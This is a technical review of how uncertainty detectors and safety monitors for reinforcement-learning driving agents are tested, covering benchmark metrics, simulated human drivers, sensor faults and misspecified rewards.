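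Low variance doesn't show that help is unnecessary, either. A truck that always waits until it times out has perfectly predictable returns, so HULA would never request help, even though an expert might take the truck across immediately. A better rule would estimate how much the expert's action would improve the return, which is closer to regret than to variance.

A threshold also doesn't limit how many calls the agent makes to an operator, because it sets only the average number. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, an operator who can answer five calls an hour could respond to only one decision in 7,200, and several calls might come at once. Operators also need time to respond. A truck moving at 15 metres per second travels 75 metres in five seconds, so it would still need a fallback while it waits for an answer.

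### Expert advice during training

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, from May 2026, uses an expert only during training. The expert is the simulator's traffic controller, which has access to the position of every vehicle. The agent queries the expert when either its epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty score exceeds a high percentile of its recent scores. It then stores the expert's actions with its own experience and learns from both.

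With this adaptive threshold, requests continue as the scores change during training. It would be a poor safety limit on the road, because a percentile of recent scores flags roughly the same share of decisions in safe and dangerous traffic. After a long stretch of danger, the threshold would rise so far that scores typical of danger would no longer be flagged. The study sensibly used a fixed percentile value as the threshold in its separate test of flags in operation.

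The agent also has to follow the expert for several steps once it has asked, a commitment period, and then drive alone for a cooldown period. A single step of advice would show it only a fragment of a manoeuvre. The table gives success rates at unfamiliar junctions without the expert, where the budget is the share of training steps during which advice was available:

| Training | Budget | Success, dense traffic | Success, densest traffic |
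|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | – | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 step of advice, 1 alone | 50% | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| 5 steps of advice, 5 alone | 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 5 steps of advice, 5 alone | 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 5 steps of advice, 5 alone | 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| 10 steps of advice, 20 alone | 50% | 65.9% | 53.4% |

Five steps of advice worked better than one, and too large a budget made the agent perform worse than it did with no expert. The gains are uncertain because the best setting beat having no expert by only five to seven percentage points, while results, which came from three training runs per setting, typically varied by three to ten points.

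The study also tested ending the advice early, using a comparison similar to UBRL's vote. The program estimates the probability that the agent's action is better than the expert's, judged by their worst returns. The agent takes over when this probability exceeds a limit that falls with every step. For example, if the limit starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 10% per step, an agent with a steady estimate of 0.7 would take over after three steps, when the limit reaches 0.66. At the 75% budget, early stopping raised success in dense traffic from 64.2% to 72.1%. At the 50% budget, success went from 73.5% to 71.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

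## How detectors are tested

Researchers usually test a detector by training an agent in one environment, changing the environment's physics or corrupting the agent's observations, and checking whether the uncertainty score rises. They label every step after the change as abnormal and every unchanged step as normal, then use the AUROC to measure how well the score separates the two. The test is easy to run because researchers know exactly when the change began, so they don't need to observe accidents or judge whether a decision was good.

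### Altered physics and blurred screens

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an early shared benchmark of this kind, with three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling a pendulum and playing the video game Pong. In the cart task, they set gravity, masses, pole length and force to between a tenth and ten times their normal values. In Pong, they added noise, blur or pixelation to the screen. They compared ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of whole units.

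They concluded that ensembles worked best, but the main results tables give only the best of several training runs. With a pole four times the normal length, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, but its average over five runs was 0.883, almost the same as DropConnect's 0.880. On the pendulum, the ensemble's highest average was 0.60, while dropout reached 0.68 on a different altered version. Stronger disturbances weren't always easier to detect. As the blur in Pong increased, the ensemble's best AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.84.

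Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested the detectors only on altered versions of the environment in which the trained agent failed. This ensures that the unfamiliar conditions are ones that cause real failure, but it leaves out harmless changes, so the test does not penalize a detector that flags every change.

### Noise that is correlated over time

Many tests add fresh random noise at every step, but a smudge on a camera lens distorts every image in the same way. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore designed anomalies in which each noise value depends on earlier ones, for example:

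noise now = 0.95 × noise one step ago + a new random shock

During training, the agents experienced noise that was uncorrelated from one step to the next. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated but stayed the same size. PEDM, which compares the next state with a transition model's predictions, was little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the true state. This is unsurprising, because correlated noise changes less between steps, which may even make the next observation easier to predict.

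Their own detector, DEXTER, examines the last ten observations together. For each number in the state, such as the cart's position, it computes 794 statistics of the ten values, including the maximum, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. The forest repeatedly splits normal data at random values, and a point is unusual if few splits separate it from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores over all the numbers in the state. It had the highest AUROC in 28 of the 30 tests with correlated noise in simulated control tasks.

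A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up small deviations over time. At each step it adds the current score minus the normal average to a running sum, and resets the sum to zero if it becomes negative. Suppose the normal average is 0.40 and the scores rise to 0.45 after a change. One score of 0.45 may be ordinary variation, but the sum grows by 0.05 per step and passes a threshold of 0.48 at the tenth step. In the cart task with noisy observations, DEXTER+C took 13 to 23 steps on average to raise an alarm.

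Most of the 794 statistics turned out to be unnecessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) kept only the mean of the ten values and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the previous nine. Its detector had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of 24 tests with correlated noise, and it trained in about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. The paper doesn't explain why such simple statistics detect correlation, but a short calculation suggests an answer. If the noise is uncorrelated and has a standard deviation of 1, highs and lows partly cancel out, and the mean of ten values has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the noise follows the 0.95 rule and has the same standard deviation, the figure for the mean rises to 0.92. The sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the previous nine also changes, falling from an average of 18 to about 4.

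DEXTER's results on more ordinary anomalies, such as a heavier body or a constant push, are harder to explain. For ten minor disturbances in two tasks, its AUROC was always between 0.71 and 0.76. For the severe versions, it was lower in nine of the ten cases, although a larger disturbance should be easier to detect. One possible explanation is that the normal steps come from before the change and the abnormal ones from after it, so a score that drifts upwards during every episode would appear to detect the change.

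### One lander, nine faults

*OOD-RL-Bench*, from July 2026, shows how large this timing effect can be. Its agent, a DQN, reliably lands a simulated spacecraft. Eight detectors learn from 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. The tester then runs 20 flights for each of nine faults, introducing the fault at step 166.

One of the detectors measures how quickly similar stretches of flight diverge. It had an average AUROC of 0.901 when the benchmark compared steps after the fault with steps before it. But on flights with no fault, it separated steps after step 166 from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.812, so it was mostly detecting that the flight had entered a later phase.

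A matched-time comparison removes this artefact. For every disturbed flight, the program runs an undisturbed flight from the same random seed and compares the two flights' scores at the same steps, after step 166. A detector whose score was the step number would get a perfect 1 in the raw comparison but 0.5 in the matched one. The divergence detector fell to 0.539. The transition model, PEDM, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, the highest average of the eight. A detector using statistics of recent time windows came second with 0.839. Ensemble disagreement averaged 0.720, and a running sum of deviations did no better than guessing, at 0.495.

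The ensemble in this benchmark consists of networks that predict the next state. Its result therefore provides little evidence about ensembles of value networks, such as those in the truck studies, which respond to uncertainty about returns.

Some faults are much harder to detect than others. Random sensor noise, missing readings, readings shuffled in time and a sudden shift of all readings were almost perfectly detectable, with a best AUROC of at least 0.997. When the fault replaced each observation with one from a few steps earlier, the best AUROC was only 0.697, because each delayed reading is itself a normal reading. The hardest fault to detect, which distorts the lander's motion only when the agent fires the main engine, had a best AUROC of 0.636.

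The AUROC also depends on how severe the tester makes the fault. In one sweep, the fault enlarged every change in the lander's state. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when the changes were 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when they were 120% larger. An AUROC averaged over nine faults therefore depends partly on the severity chosen for each one.

### A high AUROC and a late alarm

The AUROC covers all thresholds, but a detector in operation uses only one. The false-positive rate at 95% detection measures performance at a single threshold. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector flags 95% of abnormal steps, then measures the share of normal steps that it also flags. A detector no better than chance would flag about 95% of normal steps.

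The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate can be poor even when the AUROC is high. Suppose 18 of 20 abnormal steps score higher than every normal step, while the other two score at the median of the normal steps. The AUROC is (18 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 20, or 0.95. But catching 19 of the 20 requires lowering the threshold to that median, which also flags half of the normal steps.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the fault and the first alarm. Flights in *OOD-RL-Bench* last 334 steps after the fault begins, and a flight with no alarm counts as a delay of 334. The table shows the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each fault.

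| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Missing readings | Time-window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Shuffled readings | Time-window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Shift of all readings | Density of normal states | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
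| Stuck engine control | Density of normal states | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Changed dynamics | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Gradual drift in dynamics | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |
| Fault tied to the main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

With changed dynamics, PEDM has an AUROC of 0.927, but its first alarm comes on average 297 steps into the 334-step window. An immediate alarm in one flight out of nine and no alarm in the others would give the same average. The cause is the threshold, which the benchmark sets at the highest score in a separate set of normal data. If normal scores are usually around 1 but occasionally reach 10, abnormal scores of 4 rank above nearly all of them but never trigger an alarm.

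The detector based on time-window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC for the same fault, 0.899, but raised its first alarm after 27 steps. Its threshold follows a different rule, a high percentile of normal scores, so part of the difference in delay comes from the threshold rules. Short delays can also be accidental. For the fault tied to the main engine, the running sum was the fastest detector, with an average delay of 146 steps and an AUROC of 0.470. Any detector that raises enough false alarms will soon raise one after the fault begins, and that alarm is counted as a detection.

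### Changed situations and bad decisions

All of these measures compare the score with a label of "changed" or "unchanged" for the situation, but a flag is meant to catch bad decisions. The label is an especially poor indicator of bad decisions in *OOD-RL-Bench*, because the program adds five of the nine faults to the recording after the flight. In those cases, the agent flew on correct readings, so the fault influenced none of its decisions.

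Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured the gap directly. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 normal episodes. Then they made the box larger or heavier, placed it near the edge of the table, set it moving or replaced it with a sphere. They counted an accident when the arm dropped the box on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

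The three detectors performed well and almost equally on AUROC, the usual measure. PEDM and a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training states both averaged 0.90, and a recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead averaged 0.89.

To find out whether the flags would have prevented accidents, Haider and colleagues replayed every episode that ended in one. They stopped the arm one step before the accident, then two steps before, and so on, until stopping prevented it. Of 198 accidents, 151 were preventable, and on average the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps in advance, depending on the change. A flag counted as correct only if it came before the last moment when stopping still worked.

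| Detector | Average AUROC for detecting the change | Preventable accidents flagged in time | Flagged episodes among those with no accident to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training states | 0.90 | 52% | 85% |
| Recurrent prediction | 0.89 | 55% | 84% |
| PEDM | 0.90 | 65% | 81% |

With the moving box, PEDM's AUROC was 0.98, but it flagged only 29% of preventable accidents in time. It also flagged every episode in which there was no accident to prevent. Some of the flags counted as false positives might have been useful, because the arm sometimes failed at its task without dropping anything. Even so, a detector that flags four out of five accident-free episodes gives an operator little help in identifying the dangerous ones.

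The same experiment contains both kinds of mismatch. Moving the box to the edge of the table was mostly harmless, as the arm still succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes. Yet the nearest-state detector flagged 86% of the episodes in which there was no accident to prevent. Those flags count as correct in the usual test because the box's position was unusual. The arm also failed once in the unaltered environment. Every step of that episode is labeled "normal", so a flag on the decision that went wrong would have counted as a false alarm. Hoel's 2020 intersection agent is a more serious case. It sometimes crashed in familiar traffic, and the flags that prevented those crashes would all lower its AUROC in such a test.

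Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a perfect detector of changes would not solve the problem for image classifiers. They knew which test images were altered or came from unknown classes, so they could simulate a detector that identified all of these images correctly. In most tests with unknown classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made errors on ordinary images. It did worse in tests with altered images. It also rejected many correct answers. When they doubled the brightness of the images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brighter images would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. In a comparison of six real detectors, the ranking for detecting changes differed from the ranking for detecting errors.

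### A test that fits the purpose

Unlike the images used to test a classifier, an agent's decisions don't come with labels, but a tester can use a simulator to label them. As in Prasad's audit of predicted risk, the tester can restart the simulation many times from the state in which the agent made a decision. The agent acts in half of the runs, and the fallback takes over in the rest. The decision is bad if the agent's action leads to failure clearly more often than the fallback does.

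With such labels, the tester can plot the failure rate among accepted decisions against the share of decisions flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 junction crossings would end in a crash, and each detector may flag 100 crossings:

| Detector | Crashes among the 100 flagged | Crashes among the 900 accepted | Failure rate of accepted crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 5 | 45 | 5.0% |
| Useful detector | 30 | 20 | 2.2% |
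| Detector of harmless novelty | 2 | 48 | 5.3% |

Random flagging leaves the failure rate among accepted crossings at 5% however many it flags, so its curve is flat. A useful detector's curve falls below this line. The last detector might have an excellent AUROC for detecting unfamiliar situations, but it flags crossings that are safer than average, so the failure rate among the accepted ones rises slightly.

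This curve treats every flagged crossing as safe, which is true only if the fallback never fails. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier measures for leaving out the harm from wrong rejections, and propose three that include it. Safety gain is the harm the monitor removes minus any harm it adds. Residual hazard is the harm that remains, compared with a system that makes no errors. Availability cost is the loss of performance, such as time spent waiting.

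Suppose the fallback prevents 24 of the 30 crashes that the useful detector flags, but stopping causes 4 new crashes in the 70 flagged crossings that would have gone well. The total is then 30 crashes instead of 50: 20 that were not flagged, 6 that the fallback failed to prevent, and 4 that it caused. The safety gain is 20 crashes per 1,000 crossings, and the residual hazard is 30. With the same fallback, random flags would prevent 4 crashes and cause about 5, making the truck slightly less safe than it would be with no flags.

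*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft, which made errors on about 20% of images. Three monitors together rejected about half of the errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3. If that cost is the share of all images rejected needlessly, the monitors rejected about 40% of all images. In that case, random rejection at the same rate would have caught 40% of the errors, so the monitors did only modestly better than chance.

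Recorded decisions are not enough to test a detector for an agent, because a flag changes what happens next. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes simulator tests that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and count both the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. The 2021 junction study used a similar test but did not compare the detector's flags with random ones. For a fair comparison, the random flags would have to come in runs as long as the real ones, since a truck that brakes for two seconds behaves differently from one that brakes for a single step twenty times.

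Testing whether flags prevent failures takes many episodes when failures are rare. To show reliably that flags cut a crash rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester would need about 4,700 independent episodes with the flags and as many without. Replaying the same scenarios in both conditions can reduce this number, because differences in traffic then no longer affect the comparison.

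## Which sources of uncertainty are missed, with human behaviour in driving as the main case

Most tests of detectors change the physics or the sensors, but a driving agent also has to deal with other people. Whether an uncertainty score responds to another driver's behaviour depends on whether similar behaviour occurred in training and whether the agent's inputs reveal it.

### Hidden intentions

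In one dense-traffic episode of the 2021 junction study, the truck is creeping towards the junction at 1 metre per second when a car approaches from the west. The car has slowed down because the one ahead of it turned off. The agent can't observe whether it will turn too or go straight on. Because the car is slow, the agent expects it to turn and gives "go" the highest mean value. But the predicted return distribution includes a few negative returns for the possibility that the car goes straight on. The variance is 12.0, and Hoel and colleagues note that any variance limit below this makes the truck stop, which prevents a collision.

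In the simplified case with returns of +10 and −10, a variance of 12 corresponds to a crash risk of about 3%. The network could learn this risk because the simulator contains both kinds of driver. Ensemble disagreement adds little here, because well-trained networks predict similar average outcomes. The spread of returns is the right score for hidden intentions, as long as the mix of intentions on the road resembles that in training.

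### Visibly strange behaviour

The networks in Hoel's ensembles could disagree about a car travelling at 23 metres per second, because that speed is outside the training range and speed is one of the truck's inputs. A driver looking at a phone is just as unusual, but gives the truck the same inputs as an attentive driver. A camera that showed the driver's face would reveal the difference, but it would also make many harmless situations look unfamiliar, such as a driver in a costume.

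Hoel and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in simulation could use its disagreement score on real roads to find situations missing from the simulator and add them automatically. This could work for speeding cars and odd manoeuvres, but not for people who look ordinary but respond differently from the simulated drivers.

### Ordinary-looking people who respond differently

Suppose crossing cars must give way to the truck. In the simulator 98% of them do, but on the road only 80% do. Their positions, speeds and headings are the same in both. If the truck goes, the return is +10 if the car gives way and −10 if it doesn't. If the truck waits, the return is always 8.

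The truck meets this state thousands of times in training. Every network's targets come from simulated outcomes, so the networks' values for going all approach the simulated mean, 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 = 9.6, and their disagreement shrinks towards zero. A network that learns the return distribution perfectly learns the simulator's distribution, which has a variance of 400 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 7.84.

On the road, the weights no longer change and the input is the same as before, so the outputs are also the same:

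| | Agent's prediction | Truth on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the car yields | 98% | 80% |
| Mean return of going | 9.6 | 6 |
| Variance of the return | 7.84 | 64 |
| Better action | Go | Wait |

With a variance limit of 9, the decision passes, although the true variance is seven times that. A limit low enough to flag the decision on the road would also flag it in the simulator, where going is the right choice.

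Any score computed from the current state and the trained weights, such as policy entropy or the spread of a transition model's predictions, is the same for the same state, whoever is driving the other car. If the agent also remembers the last few seconds, the score is the same for identical histories. This doesn't depend on the numbers above or on poor training, and more training in the same simulator only makes the agent more certain of the wrong value.

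A transition monitor's prediction error can differ, but only once the other driver has acted. Even then, one car that fails to yield is not an anomaly, since 2% of the simulated cars did the same. The simulator is wrong only about how often this happens. In 50 crossings, it predicts one such car on average, while the road produces ten. An alarm set to go off at the fourth such car would do so within 50 crossings about 99% of the time on the road, and less than 2% of the time if the simulator were right. But in this example every car that fails to yield causes a crash, so the alarm would come with the fourth crash. It would be safer to record how often people yield to trucks with human drivers, assuming that they treat automated trucks the same way.

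### How simulators model drivers

Reinforcement learning needs millions of interactions, and *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 review, notes its heavy reliance on simulation and the resulting gap to reality. Hoel's intersection studies control the other cars with the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead. Tram (2024), in *Learning When To Drive in Uncertain Scenarios*, gives it as:

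acceleration = maximum acceleration × [1 − (speed / desired speed)^δ − (desired gap / actual gap)²]

The desired gap grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing in on the car ahead. For example, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its driver wants to go at 12. The desired gap is 12 metres and the actual gap is 24. With the common choice of δ = 4, the car accelerates at 1 − 0.48 − 0.25 = 0.27 of its maximum. Random desired speeds make the cars differ, but the formula has no term for attention, impatience or eye contact.

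In the 2020 intersection study by Hoel and colleagues, a quarter of the cars stop at the intersection and the rest drive on, whatever the agent does. In the 2021 study, the cars ignore the truck. Neither agent can learn that its own movements influence other drivers. Since most real drivers would brake for a truck that pulled out, this may make the agent too cautious. The simulation can also understate risk. Its cars slow down near the junction mainly to turn or because of a car ahead, but a real driver may slow down to read a sign and then go straight on, so the 3% risk in the turning-car episode could be far too low.

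Zhou and colleagues explicitly leave other people's intentions and sensor noise out of their uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning. They used the reactive cars built into the CARLA simulator, with randomized driving parameters. An agent trained among such cars could learn to rely on reactions that real drivers don't always show.

Recent tests of agents in new environments do not necessarily include new human behaviour. Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in one CARLA town, in heavy rain and fog at night, and tested it in two others, where it succeeded in 85% and 100% of attempts. The streets were new, but the traffic still consisted of simulated drivers. The system uses its ensemble only during training, so the deployed policy has no disagreement score to flag unfamiliar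 behaviour. Uddin and colleagues leave transfer to real roads to future work.

A designer can make the simulated people more varied. Suppose the share of cars that yield varies between training episodes, from 70% to 100%, and the agent can't observe it. On average 85% yield, so the predicted mean return of going falls to 7 and the variance rises to 51. The agent now waits, and a limit of 9 would flag going. The spread of returns now includes the designer's ignorance about real drivers. However, the truck also waits in places where 98% of drivers would yield.

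### Estimating what a driver intends

An agent can also try to infer a driver's intentions from how the car moves. In the 2020 study, hidden intentions made the problem partially observable, but the latest observation proved sufficient in its scenarios. Tram, a co-author of that study, later explicitly modelled the intention as a hidden part of the state.

Drivers with different intentions can behave alike at first. Tram compares drivers who approach an intersection at 12 metres per second. A driver who means to give way starts braking, and so does a cautious driver, who speeds up again after two seconds. The agent can't be certain that the driver who means to give way will stop until three seconds after the braking began. A truck at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres in that time, more than the 37.5 metres it needs to stop.

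Tram's agent therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible intention, and updates it after every observation. For an intention that stays fixed, the rule is:

new belief ∝ old belief × probability of the observed movement under that intention

Suppose the agent starts with a 50% belief that the car will yield. The car brakes, which 90% of yielding drivers and 30% of the others do at this distance, so the belief rises to 75%. The car keeps braking, which 90% of yielding drivers and 10% of the others do, and the belief rises to 96%. If going gives a return of +10 when the car yields and −10 when it doesn't and they crash, the variance of the return from going falls from 100 to about 14 after both observations. Tram calculates the belief with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the car's state and intention, moves each forward with the driver model, and gives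 more weight to those that match the new observation.

The tests included at least one car due to reach the crossing point at the same time as the agent. In a second test, cars could overtake a yielding car, which never happened in training.

| What the agent receives | Collisions in familiar traffic | Collisions with overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| True intentions | 1.05% | 10.05% |
| One estimated intention per car, same network | 1.35% | 4.60% |
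| Values averaged over the belief, same network | 5.70% | 5.95% |
| Intention probabilities, trained on them | 3.70% | 2.53% |
| All the particles, trained on them | 12.15% | 3.70% |

In familiar traffic, a good estimate of whether another driver intends to yield is almost as useful as knowing the driver's true intention. The estimate counts a car as yielding only if the estimated probability of yielding exceeds a threshold, and raising this threshold led to fewer collisions and more stops.

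With overtaking, the agent that knew the true intentions crashed most often. In training, a yielding car held up every car behind it, so the agent could treat the lane as blocked. Once cars could overtake, knowing that one car would yield probably made the agent too confident about the cars behind it. Agents trained on uncertain intentions did better, which Tram attributes to their more cautious approach. The agent trained on intention probabilities reached its goal in 97% of these episodes, up from 86%, but the two columns are not directly comparable because overtaking also opens larger gaps between cars.

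The accuracy of a belief also depends on the driver model behind it. The probabilities of 90%, 30% and 10% in the example would come from the simulator. If real drivers who intend to go first brake just as often as those who yield, braking reveals nothing about their intention, and the belief should have stayed at 50%. Estimating intentions reduces the uncertainty about which simulated driver the agent is facing, but it can't show whether real drivers behave like any of the simulated ones.

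### Tests against recorded and learned traffic

Tests since 2025 give some idea of how much the choice of simulated drivers matters. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses three kinds: recorded cars that repeat their original paths, rule-based cars (such as those using IDM), and cars controlled by a network trained on human driving.

Recorded cars show real behaviour but can't react to other vehicles. *RLFTSim* (2026) argues that this makes them unrealistic once another vehicle starts to act among them. *DriveMLP* (October 2026) still trains a policy entirely among replayed cars, because its reward compares the policy's path with that of the recorded human driver. If the other cars reacted to the policy, that path might no longer be a sensible target. Rule-based cars react only in limited ways. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) note that IDM cars can't respond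 to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, and warn that such passive traffic can hide a planner's weaknesses. Pedestrians and cyclists are harder still to simulate. The nuPlan benchmark, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), does not make them reactive, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the rule-based cars in nuPlan with learned ones and tested the same driving programs in both kinds of traffic. The score, out of 100, combines safety, comfort and progress. These are results from the harder of two test sets:

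| Driver | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, trained to imitate people | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner, a learned planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |

The rule-based planner beat both learned planners in rule-based traffic and lost to both in learned traffic. In rule-based traffic, it even beat the path a human had driven. The comparison favours the human path somewhat, because in learned traffic only the cars that interact most with the test vehicle react, and the rest replay their recordings. The planners are also not reinforcement learning agents, but changing only the simulated drivers was enough to reverse their ranking.

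*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) studies agents closer to those discussed here. The researchers trained a policy by self-play, in which copies of the same network control all the road users. They tested it in 10,000 new nine-second scenes from recorded traffic, both among its own copies and among replayed humans. The collision rate was 1.0% among copies and 2.7% among replayed humans. The maps and starting positions came from the same collection of recordings, so the main difference was how the other road users behaved.

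The policy doesn't cause all of the extra collisions, since a replayed car can drive into it from behind. It was at fault for collisions in 2.1% of scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues reduced this to 0.7% with 30 minutes of human driving data. They first trained a small network to imitate the recorded drivers, then penalized the self-play policy for differing from that network. However, the policy left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, so its overall success rate hardly changed. With three hours of data, the overall success rate improved slightly, from 96.7% to 97.3%.

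*DriveZero* (September 2026) also uses self-play to train a policy deployed on real roads, on the grounds that rule-based and replayed cars don't respond as real drivers do. But copies of a policy don't respond as real drivers do either, as the jump from 1.0% to 2.7% shows. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that trained agents behave erratically towards other road users in denser traffic or at unusual intersections.

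Peng et al. and Cornelisse et al. measured driving performance but not uncertainty scores. To test the blind spot directly, one could train an agent with uncertainty flags in rule-based traffic, replace the other cars with cars driven by learned policies, and count how many of the additional crashes the flags prevent. If the argument above is right, the flags should prevent few of the crashes that begin with cars at familiar positions and speeds.

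### Faulty sensors and deliberate deception

The agent in the 2021 study received exact positions and speeds for every visible vehicle, and Hoel and colleagues left sensor noise to future work. Tram's simulator adds random errors to the measured positions and speeds of other cars. An agent trained this way can learn how much such errors affect its returns and include that effect in the spread of returns it predicts. A wildly wrong reading, such as a car at 200 metres per second, may instead make the networks disagree.

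Sensor errors are most dangerous when they produce a plausible state. If the sensors miss a car, the truck's agent receives the state of an empty road, which looks safe. Every uncertainty score computed from that state is low because the state is familiar, as it is with people who look ordinary. A later reading may reveal the car, but perhaps too late for the truck to stop.

Some of this uncertainty can be estimated earlier, in the system that detects objects. Uddin and colleagues pass an estimate of each detection's noise to their policy, which gives less weight to noisy detections. This prevents overreactions to false detections, but a blurred shape in fog may be a real pedestrian, so the policy also needs to become more cautious when detections are poor.

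Deliberate deception is harder to deal with because an attacker can choose the inputs. Someone who can alter the sensor data and knows the flagging system can search for a change that makes the truck go while keeping the score below the threshold. Calibration on normal driving does not protect against this because it does not cover inputs chosen to avoid the flag. Other road users can also exploit the agent without touching its sensors. If drivers learn that the truck always stops when a car edges forward, they may edge forward every time. Each movement looks ordinary but no longer means what it did in training. Anyone who can make a scene look strange enough can also trigger the flag and force the truck to stop.

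### A wrong reward

All the value-based scores measure uncertainty about the return, so they can't show that the return measures the wrong thing. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. With enough training, ten networks would all predict a high return for driving this way, and the predicted return distribution could be narrow.

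In Zhou and colleagues' left-turn experiment, the reward is 1 for completing the turn and 0 for either a collision or getting stuck, so scores based on returns can't distinguish the two failures. A 10% chance of getting stuck produces the same return distribution as a 10% chance of crashing at the same moment, with a variance of 0.09 before discounting. Any threshold on these returns that stops the car when it might crash would also stop it when it might only get stuck.

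Even a reasonable reward involves choices that the uncertainty scores do not account for. When Uddin and colleagues raised the weight on progress from 0.3 to 0.5, route completion rose by 2.1% and collisions rose by 0.002 per kilometre. The full system had 0.005 to 0.006 collisions per kilometre, so this is an increase of at least a third. An ensemble could give its decisions the same uncertainty scores whichever weighting it was trained with.

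### Sources and scores

The table shows how each score is likely to respond, assuming well-trained networks.

| Source of uncertainty | Ensemble disagreement | Spread of predicted returns | Transition prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intention, with a similar mix in training | Low | High if the outcomes differ enough | Usually low |
| Visibly strange behaviour, such as speeding | Often high, but networks can share an error | Unreliable | High only if the movement is hard to predict |
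| Ordinary-looking people who respond differently | Low | The simulator's spread | Can rise only after they act, and may require many encounters |
| Sensor noise like that in training | Low | Includes its effect on returns | Usually low |
| Implausible sensor reading | Often high | Unreliable | Usually high |
| Plausible but false reading | Low | That of the false situation | Low until later readings conflict |
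| Deliberately manipulated input | An attacker may keep it low | An attacker may keep it low | High only if the deception is inconsistent over time |
| Wrong reward | Low | The spread of the wrong quantity | No response |
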